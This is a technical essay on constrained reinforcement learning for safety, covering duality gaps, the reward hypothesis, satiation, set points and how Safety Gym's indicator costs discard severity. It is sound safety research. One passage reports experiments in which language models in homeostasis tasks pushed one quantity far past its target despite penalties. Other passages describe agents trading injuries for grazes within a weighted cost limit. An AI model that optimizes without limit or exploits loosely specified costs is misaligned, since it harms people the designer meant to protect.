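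An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic best policy, and one such policy is best from every starting state. A CMDP can lack both properties, as in an example with two states, left and right. On the right, the only action is to stay, which earns 1 under both the main reward and a second, constrained reward. On the left, the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move right and earn 1 under the main reward and −1 under the second. Only the first step counts, and the second reward must average at least zero.

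If the agent starts on the left in 80% of episodes, its best policy there is to stay with probability 0.75. The right-hand starts contribute 0.2 to the second reward on average, and moving in a quarter of the left-hand starts uses up that 0.2. The agent should never move if it always starts on the left, and should always move from there if it starts there half the time or less. Its best policy on the left depends on how often episodes begin elsewhere because the limit applies to the average over all episodes.

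A designer could insist on deterministic policies because, as Szepesvári notes, random ones are hard to defend on a website or in a self-driving car. In the toy problem, this would reduce the agent's score from 13 goals per episode to 10. In the worst case, the loss can be the whole difference between the best and worst policies. Insisting on deterministic policies also makes the search much harder. Checking whether any of them satisfies the constraints is at least as hard as the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a round trip through a graph that visits every point exactly once. The proof gives the agent a reward of 1 each time it leaves the starting point and requires its discounted total to equal the total for coming back every N steps, where N is the number of points. A deterministic policy can meet that requirement only by making such a round trip.

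### Zero duality gap

Ray and colleagues write the formula behind Lagrangian methods with the maximum over policies outside and the minimum over λ inside. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) use the opposite order when summarizing the standard approach in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. The order matters because the inner choice can depend on the outer one.

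If the policy is chosen first, minimizing over λ rules out every infeasible policy, so the highest value is 13, which the 30/70 mixture reaches. If λ is chosen first, the best value of J_r − λ·(J_c − 25) that any policy can reach is 20 at λ = 0, 16.5 at λ = 0.1, 13 at λ = 0.2 and 17.5 at λ = 0.5. The lowest of these is also 13.

The second procedure gives a value at least as high as the first, and the difference is the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero in a discounted CMDP if rewards and costs are bounded, policies may randomize, and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit. The last condition, called Slater's condition, always fails when a limit is zero and costs cannot be negative, because no policy can have a cost below zero. With finitely many states and actions, standard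 linear programming theory shows that the gap is still zero as long as a feasible policy exists.

The usual duality theorems do not apply directly because the return is not a concave function of the policy. The proof instead uses the way the best return changes with the limit. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives the occupancy measure of another policy, which satisfies the average of the two limits and earns the average of the two returns. The best return at the intermediate limit is at least that high, so the curve of best return against limit is concave. Together with Slater's condition, this proves the result. In the toy problem, the slope of the curve is 1 up to a limit of 10, then 0.2 up to 60, then 0. The argument requires randomization. Without it, the robot's best feasible return would be 10 while the dual value would still be 13, leaving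 a gap of 3.

Real agents use neural networks, which can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap then grows at most in proportion to the error with which the network can imitate an arbitrary policy, and that the bound is looser when γ is close to 1. In a grid test, an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they solved each step exactly. It widened when they made the policy coarser, so that it treated many positions alike, and the coarsest agents never learned a successful route. They concede that the networks in common use are not flexible enough for the theorem, since most output only the mean of a distribution over actions and perhaps its variance. A single bell curve is a poor fit for a policy that turns sharply left 30% of the time and sharply right the rest.

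Uncertainty about the environment can also create a gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers a designer who knows a transition probability only within a range and wants a policy that holds up in the worst case. It gives an example in which the gap is positive but shrinks to zero when the range narrows to a single number.

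Even where the duality gap is zero, finding the right multiplier is not enough to solve a constrained problem. The theorem concerns only the value of the solution, and at λ = 0.2 many policies share that value. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a zero gap appears to leave only the relatively simple task of finding the right multipliers, but Szepesvári calls it a fallacy to think that the right multiplier reduces a CMDP to an MDP. He compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well, but only the equal mixture still does well if the opponent changes strategy. Likewise, a CMDP's solution is the policy whose value would not fall if λ could change in response.

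When the toy robot trained with an adjustable λ, each fast round raised λ by 0.07 and each careful round lowered it by 0.03, so λ stayed near 0.2 with three fast rounds for every seven careful ones. Averaged over many rounds, the robot followed the optimal mixture. But the policy kept when training stops is the one from the last round, which has a cost of either 60 (fast) or 10 (careful).

Szepesvári ran a similar simulation with one state and two actions. When the multiplier changed quickly and the policy slowly, the policy converged on the optimal mixture, though with worrying oscillations. When the policy changed quickly and the multiplier slowly, the policy kept swinging between its extremes. Nearly all papers that use two speeds use the second arrangement, he says, and he thinks it cannot work. Paternain and colleagues use it and claim convergence to the optimal solution. They and Szepesvári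 can both be right, because the convergence theorem bounds the value of the dual problem without guaranteeing that the policy converges. Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that the first arrangement works. In practice, a neural network changes gradually and usually keeps some randomness, so it will probably swing less than the toy robot.

### Could a single reward do the same job?

Ray and colleagues base their claim about the range of cost functions on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number. This is slightly awkward for people who propose constraints. If one reward could express every goal, it could also express "reach as many goals as possible within the limit", and the constraint would only be a convenience. The case for Safety Gym would still hold well enough, since it rests mostly on how hard it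 is to choose a penalty. But if some goals can't be expressed this way, the hypothesis is false and the claim about cost functions needs another defence. Whether such goals exist depends on what "express" means, which several papers define precisely but differently.

Szepesvári shows that some CMDPs cannot be rewritten as MDPs with the same states and actions, because every MDP has a deterministic best policy and some CMDPs do not. He concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for anyone who starts with a constrained problem.

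The condition about the same states and actions is essential. Suppose the environment tosses a coin at the start of each episode, with a 0.3 probability of heads, and shows the robot the result. The designer sets the penalty per dangerous step to 0.1 after heads and 0.5 after tails. The robot then drives fast after heads and carefully after tails, which is the 30/70 mixture, and no other policy does as well. So one reward is enough if the designer may add a coin to the state, but the designer has to know the right mixture in advance to set the coin's probability.

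Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, describe exactly which sets of policies can be the full set of best policies for a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the current step. Such a set must contain all the policies, and only those, that choose from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. So if a policy that randomizes between two actions is among the best, a policy that always takes the first is too. No Markovian reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only best policy. Likewise, if a CMDP's solution has to randomize, it can be one of the best policies for a Markovian reward, as the 30/70 mixture is at λ = 0.2, but never the only one.

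In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider only deterministic policies, so the 30/70 mixture does not arise. They do not cover constrained problems and refer readers to Szepesvári for those. They ask whether a designer can express a task as a Markov reward when the task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole trajectories. They prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks of each kind, and they give efficient algorithms that find a reward or determine that none exists.

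One of their examples resembles a cost limit. An agent has two actions in each of two states, and every policy is acceptable except the one that takes the second action in both. Any reward that makes all three acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable one optimal. If the agent visits each state once, a designer can describe the same set of acceptable policies with a cost of 1 for each use of the second action and a limit of 1.

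The obstacle disappears if the acceptable policies only have to score higher than the unacceptable one and don't have to score the same as each other. A reward that favours the first action in both states then works. The same approach works for any single cost limit, because a reward equal to minus the cost ranks every feasible policy above every infeasible one. But that reward also ranks idling above careful driving, because it doesn't account for the task.

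Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences instead of policies. A goal, for them, is a ranking of probability distributions over histories, where a history is a record of everything that the agent observes and does. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such a ranking if and only if it satisfies five axioms, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step. The first four are the classic axioms of expected utility from von Neumann and Morgenstern:

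- Completeness: the ranking compares any two options, if only to call them equal.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

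Under the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, putting the same first step before two possible futures only scales the strength of the preference between them by that step's discount factor. Without this axiom, a reward still exists, but it may depend on the whole history.

A cost limit violates two of the classic axioms. When Ray and colleagues compare trained agents, they rank every agent that violates the constraint strictly below every agent that satisfies it. If we also rank the feasible policies by return, careful driving is better for the toy robot than fast driving, which exceeds the limit. But if the robot instead idles in 60% of episodes and drives in the rest, fast driving gives an average return of 8 and an average cost of 24, which is within the limit, while careful driving gives 4 and 4. The fast version now ranks higher, so mixing both policies with the same amount of idling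 has reversed their order, which violates independence.

This ranking also violates continuity. Careful driving is better than idling, and idling is better than fast driving, so continuity requires some mixture of careful and fast driving to be exactly as good as idling. Mixtures with up to 30% fast driving return at least 10 and are better than idling, while those with more break the limit and are worse, so no mixture is exactly as good.

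The theorem on expected utility implies that no single reward can reproduce this ranking, even one that depends on the whole history. This conclusion is stronger than Szepesvári's, but it relies on a stricter requirement that the reward rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best one.

Whether this counts against the reward hypothesis or against constraints depends on how much one trusts the axioms. Bowling and colleagues note that people have historically been suspicious of the independence axiom, and that it is closely connected to objectives with several rewards or an aversion to risk. A company that must keep its fleet's average emissions below a legal limit has good reason to violate independence, because whether one dirty truck is acceptable depends on the other trucks. The same reasoning is harder to accept when the cost is injury, because under a cost limit, whether a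 robot may drive recklessly today depends on how often it stands idle on other days.

Later work mostly accepts the theorem and argues about the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that writing down a reward rules out goals with incomparable options or with values that share no common scale, and urges designers to recognize this limit. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the hypothesis as settled within its own assumptions, and uses the axioms to describe how open-ended evolution differs from the pursuit of a fixed objective.

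A reward that changes during training avoids these limits. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. CMDPs are one example. They show that a fixed Markov reward cannot, in general, express such goals, and treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward. Lagrangian methods are a simple case where λ is the only part of the reward that changes.

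The same mathematics applies to costs, for which Ray and colleagues invoked the hypothesis, so a limit on expected cumulative cost can express only some constraints. For example, a designer might want a machine with one state and two actions, turn left and turn right, to always turn the same way. Skalse and Abate use a task of this kind to show what a Markovian reward cannot express, and a Markovian cost cannot express it either. If always turning left and always turning right are both within the limit, so is turning at random at every step, because its expected cost is the average of the other two. The designer can fix this with state augmentation, by recording the previous turn in the state. A cost of 1 for each change of direction and a limit of 0 then express the rule exactly.

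## Can it say that enough reward is enough?

Under a cost limit of 25, the toy robot drives fast in 30% of episodes because every extra goal adds to its return, however many it has already reached. A CMDP's objective can have a level beyond which more of something good adds nothing, a property called satiation, but the standard tasks have no such level.

The total reward in an episode is always finite, because a robot can only cover so much floor before time runs out, but any increase the robot can achieve still counts as an improvement. In the Goal, Button and Push tasks, each success brings a new target, so the robot never finishes. Ji and colleagues kept this design in Safety-Gymnasium, and in their Velocity tasks only the cost discourages speed.

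The rules for comparing agents also put no upper limit on reward. If two agents meet the cost limit after equal training, Ray and colleagues rank the one with the higher return first, as long as its cost rate is no worse. At equal cost rates, an agent that reaches thirty-one goals therefore ranks above one that reaches thirty. Their argument that safety saturates supports limiting cost but not reward.

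### Ten deliveries

Suppose a robot has to bring lunch to a hospital ward with ten patients, so any meals beyond the tenth are useless. Policy A always makes ten deliveries. Policy B uses an unreliable lift, and the robot is equally likely to get stuck and deliver nothing or to make 22 deliveries. Assume for now that neither policy incurs any cost, so both are feasible under any cost limit.

B has an expected return of 11 and A has 10, so a robot that maximizes expected return chooses B, and the patients go without lunch every other day. The designer wanted to maximize E[min(N, 10)], where N is the number of deliveries in an episode. This is 10 for A and 5 for B. The cap has to apply to each episode before averaging. Capping the average instead gives min(E[N], 10), which is 10 for both policies.

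There are several ways to tell the robot that ten is enough, and they don't all favour A.

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deliveries | 10 | 11 | B |
| At least ten expected deliveries | Met | Met | Tie |
| Nothing for deliveries after the tenth | 10 | 5 | A |
| 1/k for the k-th delivery | 2.93 | 1.85 | A |
| Reward for getting closer to a set point of ten | 10 | −1 | A |
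| At least ten deliveries in 99% of episodes | Met | Not met | A |

### Swapping reward and constraint

The second row comes from turning the problem around:

minimize J_c(π) over all policies π, subject to J_r(π) ≥ 10

This is still a CMDP. The new reward is minus the old cost, the new cost is minus the old reward, and the cost limit is −10. Ji and colleagues' definition permits this because it allows negative costs.

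The swap works well for the toy robot with three behaviours. To average ten goals with the fewest dangerous steps, the robot drives carefully in every episode, with 10 dangerous steps in each. It no longer mixes in fast driving to use up its allowance, as it did under the limit of 25.

In the hospital, A and B both satisfy the constraint, so the robot chooses the one with the lower expected cost. If any episode with deliveries involves 10 dangerous steps and a robot stuck in the lift causes no danger, A has a cost of 10 and B an expected cost of 5, so the robot chooses B. It can reduce the expected cost to about 4.5 by following B in ten episodes out of eleven and standing idle in the other, which still gives exactly ten expected deliveries. The swapped problem therefore expresses "enough on average". That might suit a warehouse, where a surplus on Monday covers a shortage on Tuesday, but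 extra lunches on Monday don't help hospital patients who get none on Tuesday.

### Counting deliveries in the state

Any fixed positive reward per delivery favours B, because a reward of w gives A an expected return of 10w and B 11w. To favour A, the reward has to depend on how many deliveries the robot has already made, which a Markov reward can do only if the state includes that number.

So the designer adds a counter n to the state, which starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each delivery. A delivery earns 1 if n is below 10 and nothing otherwise. The return is then min(N, 10), and A scores higher. The costs and the limit don't change, the next state still depends only on the current state and action, and the usual algorithms still apply. This objective also satisfies the axioms of expected utility, unlike a ranking that puts every infeasible policy last.

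The formalism can express satiation, but the benchmarks' default rewards don't include it. A researcher could, for example, add a counter to the Goal task and give no reward for reaching goals after the tenth. They would also have to change the dense reward, or the robot would still be rewarded for moving towards the eleventh goal.

Adding a counter to the state requires the designer to choose a target, here ten, and define what counts as a delivery. It also enlarges the state space. A counter from 0 to 10 multiplies the number of states by 11, and two such counters, for meals and medicines, multiply it by 121. A neural network needs only one extra input for each counter, but it has to learn that crossing the same corridor is worthwhile after nine deliveries and not after ten. If the designer includes the counter in the reward but leaves it out of the agent's observations, the same delivery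 sometimes produces a reward and sometimes doesn't, and the agent can't tell when to stop.

After the tenth delivery, the robot earns no reward whatever it does, so it learns nothing more about the task from those steps. It may also wander through hazards, as long as its average cost stays within the limit. Ending the episode at the tenth delivery avoids both problems but gives the robot new incentives. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that collects bonuses may put off the end of an episode to collect more, while one that receives penalties may try to end it as soon as possible.

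Discounting also gives a robot a reason to hurry, because a late delivery earns less than an early one. A robot with capped deliveries can no longer gain by making more of them, but it can still gain by making them sooner.

A designer who is unsure where to put the cap can instead make the reward shrink with each delivery, for example by giving 1/k for the k-th, so that the first earns 1 and the tenth earns 0.1. B then earns 3.69 on its good days, only slightly more than the 2.93 that A earns every day, which isn't enough to make up for B's bad days. The total never stops growing, because a 23rd delivery would still add something. This reward also needs a delivery counter, limited only by the length of the episode.

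### Set points

Some goals are to keep a quantity, such as a battery's charge or a room's temperature, at a certain level. Biologists call the body's regulation of such quantities homeostasis, and the target value is the set point. Too little and too much of the quantity are both bad, whereas if reward is capped at ten deliveries, an eleventh is useless but does no harm.

A set point fits into an ordinary reward. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, as *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) presents it, pays the agent for getting closer to the set point:

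r_{t+1} = β·(D_t − D_{t+1})

D_t is the distance from the set point at step t, and β is a positive constant that sets the scale. If the state includes the level, this reward depends only on the current state and the next one.

Over an episode of T steps without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel, and the return is β·(D₀ − D_T). The return is at most β·D₀, however long the episode lasts, and the agent earns that maximum by finishing at the set point. If the hospital robot has a set point of ten deliveries and β = 1, policy A starts at a distance of 10, ends at 0 and earns 10. Policy B earns 0 when it gets stuck. When it makes 22 deliveries, it ends at a distance of 12 and earns −2, so its average is −1.

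Because only the final distance matters, an agent could let its battery run nearly flat in the middle of an episode and recharge at the end without losing anything. Discounting changes this. In a process without an end, the discounted return is

β·[ D₀ − (1 − γ)·(D₁ + γ·D₂ + γ²·D₃ + …) ]

Every step away from the set point now reduces the return, and later steps reduce it less.

The *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes giving artificial agents internal variables, such as available energy, heat and strain on their motors, each with a preferred operating range instead of a single target. The edges of a range can be soft, so that a small deviation matters less than a large one. The agent's actions, its surroundings and random noise all change the variables. The paper describes the scheme as compatible with reinforcement learning.

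### Task success as a constraint

Roy and colleagues did much of their work at the games company Ubisoft, where designers care how a character moves as well as whether it arrives. In their Arena environment, an agent has to reach a green tile while following up to five rules, which are to stay out of lava, stay on the ground most of the time, look at a marker, obey a speed limit and not run low on energy. Each rule has an indicator cost, and its limit is the share of steps in which the agent may break it, instead of a total. For example, the agent may stand in lava in at most 1% of steps and look away from the marker in at most 10%.

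They first tried fixed penalties. For each rule they tested seven penalty weights, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. With one rule, many weights gave good results. With two rules, 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that followed both and did well at the task. With three rules, none of the 343 did. These agents trained for 3 million steps, while the later constrained agents with all five rules trained for 10 million, so the comparison somewhat favours constraints. Still, the number of combinations grows sevenfold with each added rule, and a designer would need luck to find a good one by hand.

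With a Lagrangian method, the agents could learn to follow any one of the rules and still reach the tile. When they had to follow all five, they obeyed the rules but failed at the task entirely. Roy and colleagues then made success a constraint too, by requiring the agent to reach the tile in at least 99% of episodes. While the success rate was below 99%, its multiplier rose, which gave the agent a reason to break some rules temporarily and find its way to the tile. By the end of training, the agents satisfied all the constraints and completed the task.

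Success gives the agent little guidance, because it either reaches the tile or doesn't. The main reward also includes a reward for progress towards the tile. A second version multiplies the main reward by its own weight or the multiplier on success, whichever is larger. This version learned much faster across five training runs. The method also worked in OpenWorld, a much larger map with buildings, tunnels and uneven ground, where the agents followed four rules and had to succeed in at least 80% of episodes. Training there took up to 50 million steps.

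This design already uses state augmentation. The Arena agent's observation has 53 numbers, including how often it has triggered each cost so far in the episode and how much time remains.

The last row of the table applies the same idea to the hospital. If the state includes a delivery counter, the designer can assign a cost of 1 at the end of any episode with fewer than ten deliveries and set a limit of 0.01. A never incurs this cost and B incurs it half the time, so B is infeasible. If the objective is then to minimize dangerous steps, the robot gains nothing by making an eleventh delivery or raising its success rate above 99%.

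In Roy and colleagues' method, an agent that meets its constraints goes back to maximizing the main reward, because they want to keep "a true maximisation objective". The success constraint sets a minimum for performance but no maximum. In Arena this makes little difference, because the episode ends when the agent reaches the tile, so it can't succeed twice. It can still improve by succeeding in more than 99% of episodes or by arriving sooner, and arriving sooner matters a good deal with their discount factor of 0.9.

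### Putting objectives in order

Thresholded lexicographic methods rank objectives by priority. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes a version that Vamplew and colleagues proposed in 2021, in which the agent first improves its safety objectives until they reach a threshold and only then maximizes performance.

When some policy meets every threshold, a lexicographic agent behaves much like one in a CMDP, choosing the policy with the highest return among those that meet the thresholds. When no policy meets them all, the CMDP has no solution, but the lexicographic agent still gets as close as it can. Neither formulation limits how much return the agent seeks. To specify that ten deliveries are enough, the designer has to give deliveries a threshold too and rank another objective after them, such as saving energy. That threshold must apply to each episode, because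 A and B both pass a threshold on expected deliveries.

Pihlakas suggests a softer rule for many safety objectives. The agent may accept a small deviation in exchange for better performance, but the weight on the deviation grows exponentially with its size, so even very high performance cannot easily outweigh a large deviation.

### Can agents learn to stop?

A designer can write a reward that satiates, but an agent still has to learn from it. Pihlakas built a set of small grid worlds to test whether agents can, first released in September 2024 and revised in November 2025. The agent moves around a five-by-five floor. In the simplest world, it earns reward for eating, without limit. In the homeostasis world, it can observe how full it is, and it loses points for being too hungry or too full. Other worlds add a need for drink, or gold and silver coins that the agent can collect without limit.

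Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms from scratch for about a million steps in each of 100 trials, then tested them on episodes of 400 steps. He compared them with an agent that acts at random and one that follows hand-written rules. DQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, did best overall of the three. The table gives DQN's scores with a simple network when the layout varied between episodes.

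| World | Random | DQN | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.90 |
| Food and dangerous tiles | −1.15 | 19.47 | 19.89 |
| Food homeostasis | −90.75 | −90.68 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink homeostasis | −181.76 | −182.10 | 16.12 |

DQN learned to collect food and to avoid danger almost as well as the hand-written rules, but when the task had a set point, it did no better than chance. The hand-written rules show that the homeostasis worlds are solvable. When the layout stayed the same throughout training and testing, DQN's food homeostasis score improved to −72.91, still very poor. Longer training or better-chosen settings might also help. The averages combine the penalties for hunger and overeating, so they don't show whether the agents ate too much or too little. But the task is an ordinary MDP, so a reward can express the set point, and the failure was in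 learning.

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave language models similar problems without a map. At each step, the model received the current levels and its last reward as text and replied with the amounts to consume. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did ten trials of 100 steps on every problem. Both could usually hold one level near its target despite random disturbances. With two independent levels, they often started well and then pushed one far beyond its target.

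In one trial, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of the second good at step 31, then 20, then 25. With a few interruptions, it kept adding five units at a time until step 99, when it consumed 325 units and the level was 10,984 above the target. The reward penalized this throughout. In another problem, the models had to divide ten units per step between two goods with diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one trial with a fairly even split, but by step 11 it was putting everything into the first good, and it ended with 1,076 units of the first and 154 of the second. A hint to balance the two goods improved results considerably, though some trials still failed.

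Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these trials to illustrate the failures, and they give no total scores. Some trials went well to the end. The experiment involved no training, so the models had to infer the objective from the prompt and the rewards they had seen. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The cause is uncertain. The models may have copied their own recent actions, or they may have fallen back on maximizing without limit. To explain the second possibility, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta contrast reinforcement learning, where more is better by default, with control systems such as thermostats, whose design includes the idea of "too much" (*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*). They did not test this hypothesis.

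### The case for maximizing reward

Many tasks have no natural stopping point. A courier company earns money on every parcel, so a robot that stopped at ten would leave safe, useful work undone. If the costs cover every harm and the limits are right, a feasible policy with a higher return is better, and Ray and colleagues rank agents on that basis. A cap on reward would also be one more number for the designer to guess, like the fixed penalty that constraints were supposed to replace. In a benchmark, it would hide differences between agents, because every competent agent would reach the cap.

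Pihlakas accepts part of this. He applies homeostasis to biological needs and safety, where excess does harm. He leaves business goals open-ended but wants them to have diminishing returns, so that an agent doesn't pursue gold and neglect silver.

Whether limiting the reward makes a robot safer depends largely on whether the costs cover every harm. If the quickest route to each goal runs through Safety Gym's unpenalized vase, a robot with an open-ended reward always has a reason to hit it, while a robot that needs only ten goals loses that reason after the tenth. Pihlakas argues more generally that bounded objectives lower the stakes and reduce the incentive for extreme actions. This is plausible, but his benchmarks test only whether agents can hold a set point. They don't test whether agents that do so cause less of the harm that the designer forgot to penalize.

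Capping the reward at ten deliveries also leaves some of that pressure. The expected value of min(N, 10), where N is the number of deliveries, keeps rising as failures become rarer, so a policy that averages 9.999 counted deliveries ranks above one that averages 9.99. A robot could still knock over vases to avoid its last few late lunches. Requiring ten deliveries in 99% of episodes removes that incentive, but only if the robot then has something other than deliveries to optimize.

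## Can it say that some harms are worse than others?

A CMDP can represent some harms as worse than others. A designer can give a step any cost, such as 1 for a graze and 100 for an injury, and can set a separate limit for each kind of harm. The standard benchmarks mostly don't use these options. By default, Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium give every unsafe step a cost of 1, however bad it is, and researchers compare the total with a single limit.

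### What an indicator cost leaves out

Suppose a hazard is a circle with a radius of 30 centimetres. One robot drives straight through the middle in 10 steps. Another moves along the rim for 20 steps and never goes more than a centimetre inside. An indicator cost adds 1 for each step inside the circle, so the first robot's total is 10 and the second's is 20, which gives the first the better safety record. If the cost of each step were the robot's depth inside the circle in metres, the first robot's total would be about 1.5 and the second's at most 0.2.

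Collisions have a similar problem, because their cost depends on how long contact lasts rather than how hard the robot hits. A robot that scrapes slowly along a pillar for 30 steps exceeds a limit of 25, while one that rams the pillar at full speed and bounces off within one step has a cost of only 1. It could do this 25 times per episode without exceeding the limit.

The aggregate indicator also doesn't count simultaneous harms separately. Hitting three vases at once incurs the same cost as hitting one, and a robot already in a hazard incurs no extra cost for hitting any vase within reach.

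In Safety Joint, a ball-catching task, Ji and colleagues limit the forefinger's angle to 10 degrees. An angle of 11 degrees incurs the same cost as the maximum of 20, so an agent that has to exceed the limit to catch the ball incurs no extra cost by going past 11. A cost equal to the excess angle would be 1 at 11 degrees and 10 at 20 degrees.

Ray and colleagues defend the cost rate, their measure of harm during training, partly by arguing that equal total costs typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. This is reasonable if the unsafe steps are similar, as when two agents cross the same hazards in the same way, but hard to accept when one agent scrapes pillars and the other rams them.

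### How the software discards severity

Safety Gym's software does calculate how deep a robot is inside a hazard, but by default it then throws the result away. The GitHub user zifanwu (2024), in *CAL*, published the code for a later algorithm together with a copy of Safety Gym adapted for faster training. In that copy, each step inside a hazard starts with a cost of

weight × (radius − distance from the centre)

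Each point of contact with a vase, pillar, wrong button or gremlin adds a cost of 1, and a moving vase adds its speed in metres per second. The program sums these costs. By default, a setting called `constrain_indicator` is on, which makes the program then replace every cost above zero with 1, both for each kind of harm and for the total. This copy of the code may differ from OpenAI's original in some details, but Ray and colleagues describe the same default.

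Because this replacement comes last, it cancels the weights too. Raising the weight of a pillar from 1 to 100 with the indicator on won't change the costs. A comment in the code describes the replacement as removing "shaping", meaning extra signals that make a task easier to learn. So the programmers may have thought of depth as a hint to help the agent find its way out of a hazard, not as a measure of harm.

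Safety-Gymnasium's costs are also binary by default. It documents the same depth formula for its hazards, but *BaseTask*, which documents the settings that its tasks share, lists `constrain_indicator` as on by default. OmniSafe's code for recalculating hazard costs from the agent's observations has a similar option, which also makes costs binary by default. Researchers can change these defaults, and according to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects*, they can rewrite the cost formula of any object.

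Turning the indicator off does not by itself produce a sensible measure of severity. In the *CAL* copy, hazards have a default radius of 0.3, so a step in one has a cost of at most 0.3, and 0.1 on average if the robot's position is spread evenly over the circle. With the limit still at 25, such a robot could spend 250 of its 1,000 steps in hazards, ten times as many as before. Touching a vase would have a cost of at least 1, more than three times that of standing in the middle of a hazard. These ratios come from adding metres, metres per second and points of contact, each with a weight of 1, and nobody seems to have chosen them.

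Vases are a partial exception, because the default costs reflect how hard the robot hits them. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation lists both contact and velocity as costs for vases at level 2. A vase that keeps sliding after a collision therefore adds 1 to the cost at every step until it stops, and a harder hit usually sends it further. A pillar cannot slide, so ramming one adds no cost of this kind. The *CAL* copy checks for contact only once per step, after ten smaller steps of simulated physics, so in principle a robot could hit a pillar and bounce off between two checks without incurring any cost.

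### Speed or speeding?

Safety-Gymnasium's paper and documentation differ in how they define the cost in the Velocity tasks. In the paper, Ji and colleagues define it as the agent's speed, the Euclidean norm of its velocity. *Safe Velocity*, the documentation for these tasks, defines it as 1 if the speed exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

The documentation is almost certainly right, because a limit of 25 would make little sense if the cost were speed. The threshold for the simulated ant is 2.6222. An ant that ran at that speed for 1,000 steps would have a cost of about 2,622, more than a hundred times the limit, without ever exceeding the threshold. With an indicator, a limit of 25 means that the ant may exceed the threshold in at most 25 steps, on average.

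So the velocity cost doesn't measure severity either. An ant at 2.7 and an ant at 5.2 both have a cost of 1 per step, although the faster one has nearly four times the kinetic energy. Since reward grows with speed, an agent that is going to exceed the threshold should go as fast as it can.

The threshold is half the top speed that an agent reached after a million steps of training with PPO. It therefore depends on how fast that agent learned to move, and no one had to judge what speed would be dangerous. When the developers revised the thresholds, the swimmer's rose from 0.048 to 0.228 and the humanoid's fell from 2.35 to 1.41. A humanoid running steadily at 2 would be under the old threshold but over the new one.

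### Weighting grazes and injuries

A designer can make the total reflect severity by weighting each harm. Suppose a graze has weight 1, an injury has weight 100, and the limit stays at 25. This is much better than the indicator, which would allow 25 injuries per episode if each lasted one step. The weighted limit allows at most one injury every four episodes on average. But it treats that injury rate as no worse than 25 grazes per episode, and it also allows any mixture with the same average total, such as 5 grazes per episode and an injury in every fifth episode.

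The designer's choice of weight determines how many grazes count as much as one injury, and the agent can trade one for the other at that rate. Suppose a warehouse robot can drive close to the shelves, which it often scrapes, or down an aisle where people walk.

| Behaviour | Goals | Grazes | Injuries | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelves | 10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Aisle | 14 | 0 | 0.2 | 20 |
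| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are averages per episode. Both routes are within the limit and the aisle leads to more goals, so the robot always takes the aisle and injures someone in one episode out of five, on average. It stays within the limit despite these injuries because it never scrapes a shelf.

Raising the weight of an injury to 1,000 makes injuries much rarer. The aisle then has a cost of 200, so the robot can take it in only 2.8% of episodes and injures someone about once in 180 episodes. But the number of injuries still depends on the number of grazes. If an engineer fits better sensors and halves the grazes along the shelves, the robot has more of its allowance left for the aisle. It then takes the aisle in 7.9% of episodes and injures someone about once in 63, nearly three times as often as before.

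### Separate limits

Separate limits on grazes and injuries prevent this exchange. If the designer allows 25 grazes per episode and one injury per 1,000 episodes, the robot can take the aisle in 0.5% of episodes, and better sensors along the shelves do not change that. With two kinds of harm, the designer sets two numbers under either method, a weight and a limit for a weighted cost or two limits for separate constraints. It is also easier to say how often each harm is acceptable than to say how many grazes are as bad as an injury.

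Safety Gym already has separate cost signals for different kinds of object. ALF, another reinforcement learning library, lists seven that it takes from OpenAI's code: three for vases (contact, displacement and velocity) and one each for hazards, pillars, wrong buttons and gremlins. With a limit for each kind of object, a step that involves both a vase and a hazard would count towards both limits. A light touch and a hard collision with the same gremlin would still count the same, because the signals distinguish kinds of object, not degrees of harm.

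Ray and colleagues merge these signals in their experiments. This is defensible in a benchmark because the vases and gremlins are only simulated shapes, so there is no fact about which matters more, and a single limit makes algorithms easy to compare. That reasoning doesn't apply to a real warehouse, where a designer who copied the protocol would be treating harm to shelves and harm to people alike.

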